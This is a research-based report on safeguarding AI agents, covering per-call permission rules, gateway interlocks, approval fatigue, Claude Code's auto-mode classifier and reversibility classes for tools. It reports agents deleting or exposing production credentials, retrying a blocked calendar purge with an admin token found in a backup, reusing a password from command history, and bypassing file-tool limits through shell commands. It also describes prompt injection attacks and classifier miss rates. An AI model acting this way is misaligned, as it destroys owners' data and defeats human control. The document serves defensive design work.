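Qu and colleagues measured how often agents take unauthorised actions while carrying out harmless requests. They built 500 scenarios and ran them about 7,500 times in total, using four coding products and six models. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, but another contains the only copy of the production credentials. Software recorded the agent's commands and file changes, and fixed rules determined whether the agent had crossed a boundary, for instance by deleting the credentials. In the researchers' illustration of this scenario, three of the four products deleted the credentials.

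The share of runs with an unauthorised action varied widely. The last column gives the share of tasks that each product completed:

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

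With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 25 times as high in Claude Code as in OpenHands, an open-source agent. Qu and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenHands asking before it continues. This is doubtful, because they had switched off its confirmation prompts for the test. Something else in the harness, such as its standing instructions or tools, may be responsible. People who reviewed 50 runs agreed with 19 of the 25 that the rules had flagged and found none that the rules had missed. The rules therefore flagged too many runs, but not by enough to explain the gap.

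Explicit instructions had an uncertain effect. In 76 pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the user had authorised, removing the statement raised GLM-4.6's rate of overstepping in Claude Code from 0% to 17.1%. In the full set of 500 scenarios, which also differed in other ways, the rate was 14.4% when the scenario gave no boundary and 11.8% when it explicitly put actions out of bounds. That difference could be due to chance, but overstepping this often despite an explicit boundary is a good reason to enforce the boundary in software.

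*SNARE* (2026), a follow-up, found unauthorised actions in 19.5% of 10,000 runs. Its scenarios were designed to provoke such actions, so the rate should be lower in ordinary work. In one scenario, all four agents exposed production credentials while moving a database to a new format, though they could have done the task without opening the file that held the credentials.

The agents in Qu and colleagues' tests could act freely inside their sandboxes, so these rates apply to agents limited only by the model's judgement. Narrower credentials would prevent some of the unauthorised actions. But if the agent had permission to delete anything in the untidy folder, protecting the credentials file there would require a rule about individual files.

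### Progent: rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes detailed rules for each task. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule might allow the agent to send a chat message only to the owner. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the call against the rules. It applies prohibitions before permissions and blocks any call that no rule allows. The agent then receives an explanation so it can try another way to finish the task.

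In Progent, a language model writes the first rules from the user's request. If the request is to carry out the jobs listed in an email, those rules might allow the agent only to find that email. Once the agent has read it, the model can propose new rules. An SMT solver, a program that settles questions of logic, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If so, someone has to approve the change; otherwise Progent adopts it automatically. This prevents an attacker's text in an email from giving the agent more access without approval.

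Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. When GPT-4o served as the agent and also wrote the rules, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which simulates office work, banking and travel booking. On Agent Security Bench, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

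In these runs, Progent approved every request for more access, to simulate a careless user. The low attack rates show that the model wrote good rules, but they don't test the approval step. On AgentDojo, 2.5% of attacks succeeded when Progent kept its first set of rules without updates. No attack succeeded when a careful person reviewed the rules and each expansion. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when they write such rules and that an attacker's text may lead the model to loosen them. The solver detects the loosening, but this protects users only if they then refuse the change.

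The tests also measured protection against attackers, not against an agent's own mistakes. Progent's rules would probably stop an agent from calling a deletion tool that its task doesn't need. They would be less useful in the Claude Code incident, where a script followed links out of the test copy, because Progent checks the command that starts a script but not each file the script deletes. If users run Progent as a separate proxy, it can't check calls to built-in tools that bypass it.

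### What narrow permissions cost in completed work

Critics object that narrow permissions make agents useless because nobody can predict everything a task will require. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) notes that fixed permissions can leave out access that a task needs while granting sensitive access that it doesn't. In the deployment to staging, for example, the agent finished only because it took a password from the command history. In a container without the password, it would have had to stop and ask. The user would have lost some time but would have decided which password the agent used.

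How much these limits reduce task completion depends on how precise they are. With Progent, agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as without it, with a slight drop for some models. A cruder defence on AgentDojo, which removes whole tools before the task starts, reduced completion more and let more attacks through, because it had to either block a tool that the task needed or allow every use of it. The software in *Beyond OAuth*, which checks the details of each call against the user's task, allowed every harmless task in its tests. In Qu and colleagues' study, OpenHands took the fewest unauthorised actions and completed the most tasks. The study didn't vary the agents' permissions, so this result shows only that an agent can stay within its task and still finish it.

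These benchmarks use short tasks with clear goals, and a job that lasts all day is harder to plan for. An agent can instead start with little access and request more when it needs it. Xu simulated this for 23,448 sequences of Google operations, and in about 99% of them the agent ended up with no more access than if someone had planned the whole sequence in advance. These requests need not be frequent, since only 6% of Progent's rule updates on AgentDojo would have needed approval. The office assistant could start with gmail.readonly, receive gmail.modify when the owner asks it to clear out newsletters, and lose it when the job is done.

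## Checks that must pass before a harmful action runs

An agent with permission to delete newsletters can still delete the wrong messages or delete them on the wrong day. Whether a deletion should go ahead depends on facts that change, such as whether a current backup exists, so software has to check them just before the deletion runs. An interlock makes this check and blocks a hazardous action unless stated conditions hold.

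### Door switches and guard locks on machines

The standard example is a switch on a machine's protective door. The switch prevents the machine from starting while the door is open and stops it if someone opens the door while it is running.

A door switch alone is enough only if the machine stops before a person can reach the moving parts. Görnemann (2016) explains in *Design and Selection of Interlocking Devices in Accordance with EN ISO 14119* that other machines need guard locking, which holds the door shut until the danger has passed. The lock may release after a fixed delay or when a sensor confirms that the machine is at a standstill. A person can force some magnetic locks open without breaking them. If that happens, the machine must stay off for a period such as ten minutes, so that forcing the door causes as much delay as repairing a broken mechanical lock.

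ISO's standard for interlocks, ISO 14119 (2024), also covers "defeat", which means bypassing an interlock in a foreseeable way, by hand or with everyday objects such as coins, tape or a spare key. Under the standard, designers should assess why people might do this. In DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a survey by Germany's statutory accident insurers, 839 respondents, mostly safety professionals, estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27% of machines, and permanently on 10%. They most often named troubleshooting as the task that leads to it. These are rough estimates from volunteers, but a small British study, HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*, also found that managers and operators considered defeating interlocks normal.

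Stricter rules alone don't remove people's reasons for disabling safeguards. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025) tells designers to provide safe modes for setup and fault-finding, because people will eventually disable a safeguard that gets in the way of production.

### A check the agent can't edit

In agent software, a condition such as "a current backup exists" plays the role of the closed door, and the deletion is the dangerous movement. The check must run outside the model, at the gateway or the service, and use facts that the agent can't change. If the gateway relies on the model's claim that a backup exists, or on a note in a folder the agent can edit, the deletion can run without a backup.

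The settings that control the check need the same protection. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's own settings file can't turn on the mode that skips permission checks. If the file contains that setting, the session starts with manual approval instead.

A check also has to examine effects, because an agent can cause the same effect with many commands. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 77 of them, an agent could get around restrictions on the harness's own file tools by running shell commands. Filters on the text of shell commands failed too. For example, a rule against the usual delete command doesn't stop a Python program that deletes the same file. A check in the file system or at the mail service applies to every deletion, whatever command caused it.

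*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared written rules with a gate that refused destructive requests. The gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps, all from the coding agent OpenCode. In one step, OpenCode requested a calendar purge seven times, using every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file. The gate refused all seven requests because its decision didn't depend on the credential. Even without a gate, agents given a neutral rules file crossed the boundary in only 4 of 60 runs.

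The model shouldn't decide when to ask for permission. *DelegationBench* (2026) found that when models act, they ask less often than their own judgements suggest they should.

As with guard locking, a condition must stay true until the action ends. If a cleanup program removes the backup halfway through a deletion, the rest of the deletion runs without a backup. The gateway should lock the backup and recheck the conditions before each batch of deletions.

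### Freezing changes and previewing a bulk deletion

Suppose the office mailbox is nearly full, and mail in the trash still takes up space. The owner asks the assistant to permanently delete newsletters that are more than a year old. The assistant finds 6,000 messages, but 150 are invoices that a supplier sends through a newsletter service. The gateway holds the mail credential, so every deletion has to pass its checks. The thresholds below are examples that an owner could adjust.

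The first check is for a change freeze. The firm's accountant has frozen the mailbox until an audit ends on Friday. Unlike Replit's freeze, this one is a setting at the gateway that the assistant's account can't change. The gateway checks the setting before every change and rejects deletions, but still lets the assistant read mail. It shouldn't queue the deletions, because they would then run on Friday without anyone looking at them again. If the gateway can't read the setting, it should treat the mailbox as frozen.

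After the audit, the assistant repeats the request and the gateway prepares a preview. The gateway runs the search itself, saves the identifiers of all 6,000 messages, and shows the owner the senders, the dates and the number of attachments. The 150 invoices stand out because they all have PDF attachments and come from one supplier. The owner takes them off the list, which leaves 5,850 messages.

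Most commercial agents show much less. According to Zhong and colleagues in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical approval prompt contains a raw command on a single line. In their example, a user asks OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex presents a dense shell script for approval and offers not to ask again about the editing command it uses.

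Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that previews the actual effects of an agent's actions. It keeps the agent's changes separate from the real files, lists each addition, edit and deletion, and applies the changes only when the user accepts them. The agent can't accept its own changes. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes. YoloFS can't hold back changes at an outside mail service, so the gateway has to build its preview from a search.

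The owner's approval must apply to the saved list rather than the search, because the assistant could run the search again and delete messages the owner had never seen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the action that runs. The gateway should therefore delete only messages on the list, and cancel the approval if the list changes or an hour passes.

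### Verifying the backup before asking for approval

Before asking for approval, the gateway starts a separate program that copies the 5,850 messages to storage the agent can't access. The gateway then checks that each copy has the same checksum, a short code computed from a message's contents, as the original. Opening a random sample would be a weaker test, because if 5% of the copies were damaged, a sample of 20 would miss all the damaged ones about 36% of the time. Matching checksums don't prove that anyone can load the messages back into a mailbox, so the program also restores a few to a test account. If every check passes, the gateway locks the copies for 30 days.

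The backup comes first because it changes what the owner is approving. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that prompts show whether people can recover from an action, and that irreversible actions require stronger confirmation. The owner's prompt would therefore show how many messages will be deleted, that the deletion is permanent and that a verified copy exists. The owner confirms by typing "5,850", which takes more attention than clicking a button. The confirmation goes straight from the owner's login to the gateway, so the assistant can't supply it.

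Permanently deleting more than 1,000 messages also requires a second person. The gateway issues a single-use permission once two people have approved the list from separate accounts. Machine builders enforce similar conditions with trapped keys. ISO describes a device that releases a key only after someone inserts one or more others, which it then holds. The second person should see the full preview. If each reviewer catches half of all bad requests, two independent reviewers catch three-quarters, but a second reviewer who trusts the first doesn't catch any more.

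The threshold has to apply to the day's total. Otherwise, the assistant could avoid the second approval, even unintentionally, by splitting the job into batches of 900.

### Slowing the deletion and tripping a circuit breaker

Once both people have approved, the gateway deletes 50 messages and waits ten minutes so that the owner can inspect the mailbox. It then deletes up to 100 a minute, which takes another 58 minutes. If the owner takes five and a half minutes to notice a mistake and stop the job, the assistant can delete 550 messages in that time. Without the limit, it might have deleted all 5,850. The gateway counts messages rather than tool calls, because one call can delete many, and it adds up deletions across all sub-agents.

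A circuit breaker halts a run after abnormal behaviour and keeps it halted until a person intervenes. In this job, it trips if the gateway rejects three requests in a row. It also trips if the mailbox loses more messages than the gateway has deleted, since that means something else is deleting mail. It trips after a single request to permanently delete a message that isn't on the list, because the assistant has no legitimate reason to make one.

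Together, these checks add over an hour to the job and require two people. That is reasonable for permanently deleting thousands of messages but excessive for archiving one newsletter.

### Approval fatigue as a defeated guard

Confirmation protects the mailbox only if people read what they confirm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. The high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless. Users may also reject a plan because it is poor, not because it is dangerous.

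Many users also turn off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions, and 62% of users had either used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants reported reading prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them.

Users sometimes turn off these checks because prompts interrupt their work. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Weak user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of the 290 reports they studied. In 80 of these, actions ran with automatic approval, and in 31, the prompts gave too little information for a sound decision. Some reports fall in both groups.

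Experienced users supervise agents differently from new users. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users fully auto-approved actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them have probably stopped approving actions in advance and instead watch and intervene, which works for a slow mistake but not for a deletion that takes nine seconds.

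The best evidence on fatigue comes from an experiment by Anthropic. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task, and in each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had none of their own data at risk, so people may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace these prompts with an automatic check.

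People did much better in a simulation in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where 113 participants who didn't work in software supervised an assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the participants had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones. The plain-language descriptions, the small number of prompts and the high share of unwanted actions probably all helped. Even so, 12 of the 34 approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet that nobody had asked the assistant to delete.

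### How Claude Code's automatic approval works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a second model, the classifier, takes over most approvals. Software first allows edits to files inside the project and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision on everything else, erring towards blocking. If it flags an action, it checks the action again and reasons about it before deciding.

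The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decision, and instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier. But without the tool results, the classifier can't distinguish an identifier the agent found in a search from one the agent made up.

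The second look reduces interruptions but lets more harm through. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, it cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague request as consent. A request to "clear out the old newsletters" could cause the same error, because it doesn't establish that the owner wants permanent deletion.

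The measured error depends heavily on the test:

| Actions tested | Share that auto mode missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases of overstepping | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier | 7% |
| 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |

The last figure, 81%, comes from Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which describes an independent stress test. Many of the risky changes in that test were file edits, which skip the classifier, so the 81% measures the whole permission system on hard cases. The classifier's own error rate would be lower. None of these percentages is the rate for ordinary work.

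Auto mode has its own circuit breaker. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns control to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. False alarms should rarely trip the breaker. If errors were independent, three harmless actions in a row would all be blocked about once in 16 million sequences, but real errors cluster when an agent retries similar actions. The breaker is less effective against a persistent agent. If each of three different harmful attempts has a 17% chance of getting through, there is a 43% chance that at least one succeeds before the breaker trips. The bulk deletion therefore needs a fixed rule that trips on the first attempt.

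### Fewer prompts in better places

In the tester experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that people had approved. Asking a tired user to approve every command as well would have stopped only 6 more, raising the share blocked to just under 90%.

Suppose an agent in ordinary use requests 1,000 actions, 5 of them harmful. If a person has to answer a prompt for each action and catches 13.6% of the harmful ones, the agent still carries out more than 4 of them. If auto mode's classifier instead misses 17% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, it lets through fewer than 1 harmful action on average and blocks about 4 harmless ones. The comparison is rough because these rates come from different tests, but the gap is large enough to favour automatic approval for routine work.

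Data from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

The developer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it would have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. Even one of those could permanently delete a customer database, so a good average is not enough. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

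Asking people less often doesn't necessarily help them make better choices. In one version of Yan's simulation, a model flagged all seven unwanted actions, so participants saw only 10 prompts, yet they approved 46% of the unwanted actions. In another, participants set their own "allow", "ask" or "never" rules in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, received about 11 prompts each, and blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on each action individually. "Never" rules blocked every action they covered, but participants rarely chose them.

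Owners should therefore set fixed limits where they can state a boundary in advance, and have routine actions approved automatically. Prompts are then reserved for decisions that depend on information a person has and the software lacks, such as whether the firm still needs the supplier's invoices. How easily someone can undo an action is a good basis for choosing which decisions need a prompt.

When people want to stop answering the same approval question, software can offer them a narrower option than "Always Allow". *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that limits each standing approval to a stated boundary, such as emails to one company's addresses. Participants granted these limited approvals about 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited ones in the ordinary system. Like DGUV's safe mode for troubleshooting, limited approvals let people keep working without removing the safeguard.

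An owner can also test whether they still read proposals before approving them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends showing reviewers proposals that contain a serious error and having software block the action if they approve it. For example, the gateway could occasionally put the supplier's invoices back on a deletion list. If the owner approves the list, the assistant has in effect been running without human approval, and the owner should give it only permissions it can safely use unsupervised.

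## Which actions can be undone

An owner who wants to answer prompts only for actions that are hard to undo has to identify those actions in advance. A harness can always reset the agent's context, but that doesn't bring back a deleted file. Zhai and colleagues therefore classify actions by their effect on the world outside the agent. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file is reversible, because deleting it restores the earlier state exactly. Booking a ticket is compensable, since the traveller can cancel it for a fee. Deleting the only copy of a file is irreversible.

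These classes limit how well an agent can adapt when its user changes a request midway. If the new request conflicts with a compensable action the agent has already taken, someone has to bear the burden of offsetting it. If it conflicts with an irreversible action, no agent can fully satisfy it. Zhai and colleagues' short proof of this follows almost directly from their definitions. Even a more capable model can't recall a delivered email, so an owner who wants to be able to change a request needs tools that delay or offset such actions.

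In a simulated test with DeepSeek-V3 as the agent, the user sent a message that contradicted something the agent had already done. One method undid the work from the earliest conflicting action onward and kept everything before it. Another undid everything and started again. Over 144 runs each, the results scored about the same (3.07 for the selective method and 3.17 for the restart, out of 5), but the selective method discarded an average of 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for the restart. The difference in total steps was much smaller (27.6 against 30.2), and the selective method used more tokens. Its main advantage is that it leaves fewer effects to undo, which matters more in a real mailbox than in a simulation.

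### Five classes, from no effect to irreversible

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five reversibility classes, R0 to R4. Like Zhai and colleagues, they separate restoration from compensation, and they add a class for actions whose recovery depends on another person or an outside process. For the office assistant, the classes could look like this:

| Class | Email | File | Account |
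|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Search the mailbox | Read a contract | Look up a customer's balance |
| R1, restorable | Archive a newsletter | Edit a private file after saving a copy | Change an internal note after saving the old text |
| R2, compensable | Delete a draft that the assistant can recreate with a new date | Delete a report that a program can rebuild in ten minutes | Buy a subscription that the firm can cancel for a fixed fee |
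| R3, hard to recover | Delete a message that only an administrator can bring back | Delete a file that only the hosting company can restore | Disable an employee's login |
| R4, irreversible | Send a message to a customer | Publish a confidential file | Make a payment that the bank can't recall |

A call with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and a call the software doesn't recognise counts as R4. R3 also covers any change to access or availability, so disabling a login is R3 even if an administrator can enable it again in seconds.

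Under the suggested rules, an agent may take R0 actions freely and R1 actions if it reports them afterwards. It needs approval or a budget agreed in advance for R2 actions, and separate approval for each R3 action. It should never take an R4 action on its own authority, though a person can explicitly authorise one.

### Three conditions for exact restoration

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets three conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The party that acted must be able to restore that state without help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

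Documented incidents failed different conditions for undoing an action. Only Railway's staff could restore the PocketOS database, so for PocketOS the deletion was R3 at best. In the Claude Code incident, the developer had permission to restore the files but no longer had their contents, only a log of what the script had deleted.

The condition about outsiders is the easiest to overlook, because the restored data can look perfect. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, call this problem phantom compensation. In their example, an agent withdraws an offer to a supplier after the supplier has acted on it. The withdrawal doesn't reverse what the supplier did, and the agent has no tool that could.

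The same thing can happen within one firm. Trofimov and Novikov describe one branch of an agent's work reserving a meeting room while another sends invitations that name it. The first branch can easily cancel the reservation, but the guests would then have invitations to a room that nobody has booked. Undoing a change is not enough once somebody may have reacted to it, so the only dependable protection is to control who can see a change before it is final. The office assistant could, for example, leave an offer in the drafts folder until the owner has settled the price.

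### How one tool changes class

A tool's name is seldom enough to determine whether its actions can be undone. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a file-editing tool changed the file unless its arguments requested a preview. A database tool can read one row or delete a table, depending on the command it receives.

Software that lowers a tool's class for certain arguments should recognise specific safe forms, not only look for dangerous words. A database command that begins with SELECT usually only reads data, but it can call a function that changes it. When no rule matches, Waghmare and Sufi's classifier keeps the tool in the class set by its broadest effect. People and models can also miss such details. During the study, an AI assistant suggested class R0 for a tool that searches web pages, overlooking an option that writes the results to a file.

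Google avoids some of this ambiguity in Gmail by offering separate calls for trashing a message and deleting it permanently. MCP Blog (2026) describes a proposed label, "reversibleHint", that would mark this difference for any tool. The label would work well for tools that do only one of the two, but a single deletion tool with a "permanent" option would still need a rule based on that option.

An action can also become harder to undo, and so change class, if nobody notices it in time. For example, once Railway's 48-hour delay has passed, recovering a deleted volume depends on Railway's staff or on a copy elsewhere. An owner who relies on a trash folder should therefore check it more often than the service empties it.

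Whether an action can be undone also depends on who can see the result. If the assistant puts a wrong price in a private spreadsheet, the owner can restore the old one. If customers can open the spreadsheet, some may already have ordered at the wrong price.

An owner can move some actions into a more reversible class by having software save the earlier state first. Waghmare and Sufi require confirmation that the copy exists before the action runs; otherwise, the action keeps its original class. A copy can't make a disclosure more reversible, because an outsider who has seen a customer list may still know what it contains after the list is restored.

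### The registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. The 203 tools in R1 to R4 can change something, and 57% of them are in R4.

Agents use such tools much less often than these numbers might suggest. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls were irreversible. The figures are compatible because the earlier one counts available tools, while this one counts calls, nearly half of which came from software engineering. Claude classified each call in isolation, so it could easily have missed cases where an outsider had already reacted. Even at 0.8%, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would take about eight irreversible actions a day.

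### What MCP's labels leave out

MCP already lets servers label their tools as read-only, destructive, idempotent (safe to repeat with the same arguments) or open-world (interacting with outside systems). Model Context Protocol (2026) explains that the defaults are cautious, so a tool without labels counts as one that may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and is open-world. The labels are only hints. A malicious server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only, so an application shouldn't rely on labels from a server it has no reason to trust.

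None of the four labels covers whether anyone can undo an action, what that would take, or how long it stays possible. Waghmare and Sufi had to translate the labels into their own classes before comparing the two. They put read-only tools in R0, all other open-world tools in R4, the remaining destructive tools in R3, and the rest in R1. No combination of labels maps to R2, because MCP has no label for compensation.

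Waghmare and Sufi found usable label data for 481 of the 536 tools. The labels gave a different class from the registry's for 118 of these, or about a quarter, with 85 classed higher and 33 lower. Of the 85, 81 were higher because of the rule that assigns R4 to every open-world tool that isn't read-only. Much of the disagreement therefore reflects how coarse the open-world label is and how the researchers chose to translate it.

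The lower ratings are more worrying because, for 20 tools, an application that followed the labels would have skipped an approval that the registry's class required. Servers had marked ten of these tools as read-only, while the registry had placed them in R4. For another 41 tools, the labels would have led to prompts that the registry's classes didn't require. The classes are the researchers' own drafts, so these disagreements don't establish whether the labels or the classes were right.

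Many servers provide no labels. In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov collected the labels of 98,291 tools from remote servers in MCP's official registry. They found that 26% of the tools had none. A single publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every label. Without that publisher, 47% of the tools were unlabelled. Only 3.1% of all the tools carried an explicit and applicable warning that they were destructive.

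Labelling a tool as destructive usually has no effect, even when the label is correct. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the source code of 41 open-source agent applications and toolkits. In 39 of them, the label made no difference to an ordinary call: seven asked for approval with or without it, and 32 had no approval step by default. Model Context Protocol had described confirmation prompts as the most common use of such labels, but only a few products use them this way. One is the code editor VS Code, which skips its prompt for tools marked as read-only.

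Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of the destructive tools servers provide have no confirmation step of their own (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). Some server developers leave confirmation to the application, while toolkit developers leave it to whoever builds on the toolkit.

Applications could close most of this gap by prompting for every tool that its server hasn't marked as read-only or non-destructive. Yao and colleagues paired the 41 products with a sample of destructive tools that their software had flagged. Under default settings, 74.9% of the pairs allowed the tool to run without approval. This rule would reduce that share to 5.4%, but it would also raise the share of prompts for flagged tools that turned out not to be destructive from 19.9% to 82.4%, adding to approval fatigue. More accurate labels would therefore make prompts more useful, although labels don't block tools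 by themselves.

### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi also applied their classes to 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to see which actions would have been held for approval. The runs came from AgentDojo and τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In 949 of the runs, all from AgentDojo, an attacker had hidden instructions in the data the agent read.

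The study compared a simple rule, which holds any action that changes something, with a guard that also considers what the agent did earlier in the session. Once the agent has read data, the guard raises to R4 any call that could send data out, unless the owner has approved the destination.

Attackers reached their goal in 47 runs, and in 29 of these the researchers could link the success to a particular action. The session guard would have held that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 for the simple rule. The guard also caught only 18 when the researchers treated retrieving a web page as ordinary reading instead of a possible leak. Retrieval can leak data because the web address an agent requests can contain private text, which then reaches the owner of the site.

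Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have prompted 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times. The increase came entirely from the 21 runs that involved workplace chat, where prompts rose from 34 with the simple rule to 47 with the guard. Prompts fell by four in office tasks and stayed the same everywhere else. The guard's 11 extra catches also came from the chat tasks, so an owner whose agent often uses chat and the web can expect more protection and noticeably more prompts.

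Backing up files before the agent added text to them would have removed only one prompt from the harmless runs, because few actions met the conditions for restoration. This suggests that backups alone won't spare an owner many prompts in work that mostly involves customers and messages.

The replay can't show how many attacks the guard would have prevented. A person might have approved the held action, and an agent might have tried something else after a refusal. The 29 runs are also a selected group, because the researchers left out 18 successful attacks that they couldn't trace to one action.

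### When restoration erases later work

Suppose the assistant wrongly edits a shared price list at nine o'clock, and a colleague adds a new product at ten. If the owner then restores the eight o'clock version, both the wrong edit and the new product disappear.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four text files and three ways of undoing an agent's edit. One restores the whole file from a saved copy. Another restores it only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and tries to remove only the agent's changes. All four files gave the same results:

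| Colleague's later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Earlier file restored | Earlier file restored | Earlier file restored |
| In another paragraph | Colleague's edit lost | File left for a person to fix | Agent's edit removed, colleague's edit kept |
| On the same line | Colleague's edit lost | File left for a person to fix | File left for a person to fix |

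Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work every time they had edited the file since the copy was saved. A test that only compares the restored file with the saved copy would have counted each of these losses as a success. The edits came one after another, so the study doesn't show what happens if a colleague saves a change during the restoration.

Undoing an agent's action in a database can also destroy changes that other people made later. When an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it, deleting the table returned the database to its original state but destroyed the row. In another test, the agent changed a value, and the researchers restored the old value only if the agent's value was still there. This preserved later changes to the same row and to other rows, but if the same row had changed, a person had to deal with the agent's mistake.

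Some undo commands also restore less than they appear to. For example, deleting one kind of newly created SQLite table left an empty internal table behind. The leftover table is usually harmless, but it means that creating the original table is compensable and not exactly restorable.

Git's undo had a more serious exception. A commit records a set of changes in a project's history, and the soft reset command can undo the latest commit without changing the files. This worked for ordinary commits, but when the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the reset did not restore Git's markers of an unfinished merge. A developer who then committed again could record the combined work as an ordinary change, without the link to the second line of work. The registry had classed commits as R1, so that classification needs a condition about merges.

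If a colleague had committed after the agent, going back one step removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. Checking that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this.

Closing a browser tab can only sometimes be undone. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web forms in Chromium, Firefox and Safari, closed the tab and tried to recover the text. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three lost text typed in a rich editor, which allows formatting. When the page saved every keystroke on the computer, all three recovered the text exactly, even if the researchers opened the page afresh. The browsers ran under different conditions, so the browser itself may not explain why Safari's result differed. The researchers did not test drafts that a website saves on its own server, as many mail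 services do.

### How reliable the classes are

Waghmare and Sufi drafted the registry with help from AI, and the main check on it was not independent. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of those 148 ratings, 75 (51%) matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower.

Most of the disagreement was in the middle classes. Sufi agreed with 28 of 34 sampled ratings in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4, but with only one of 31 in R1, and moved the other 30 R1 tools to a higher class. Because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool, it exaggerates the overall disagreement. If the sampled rates applied to the whole registry, Sufi would agree with about 74% of the ratings. But mistakes matter most in R1, because an agent may change things in that class without asking first.

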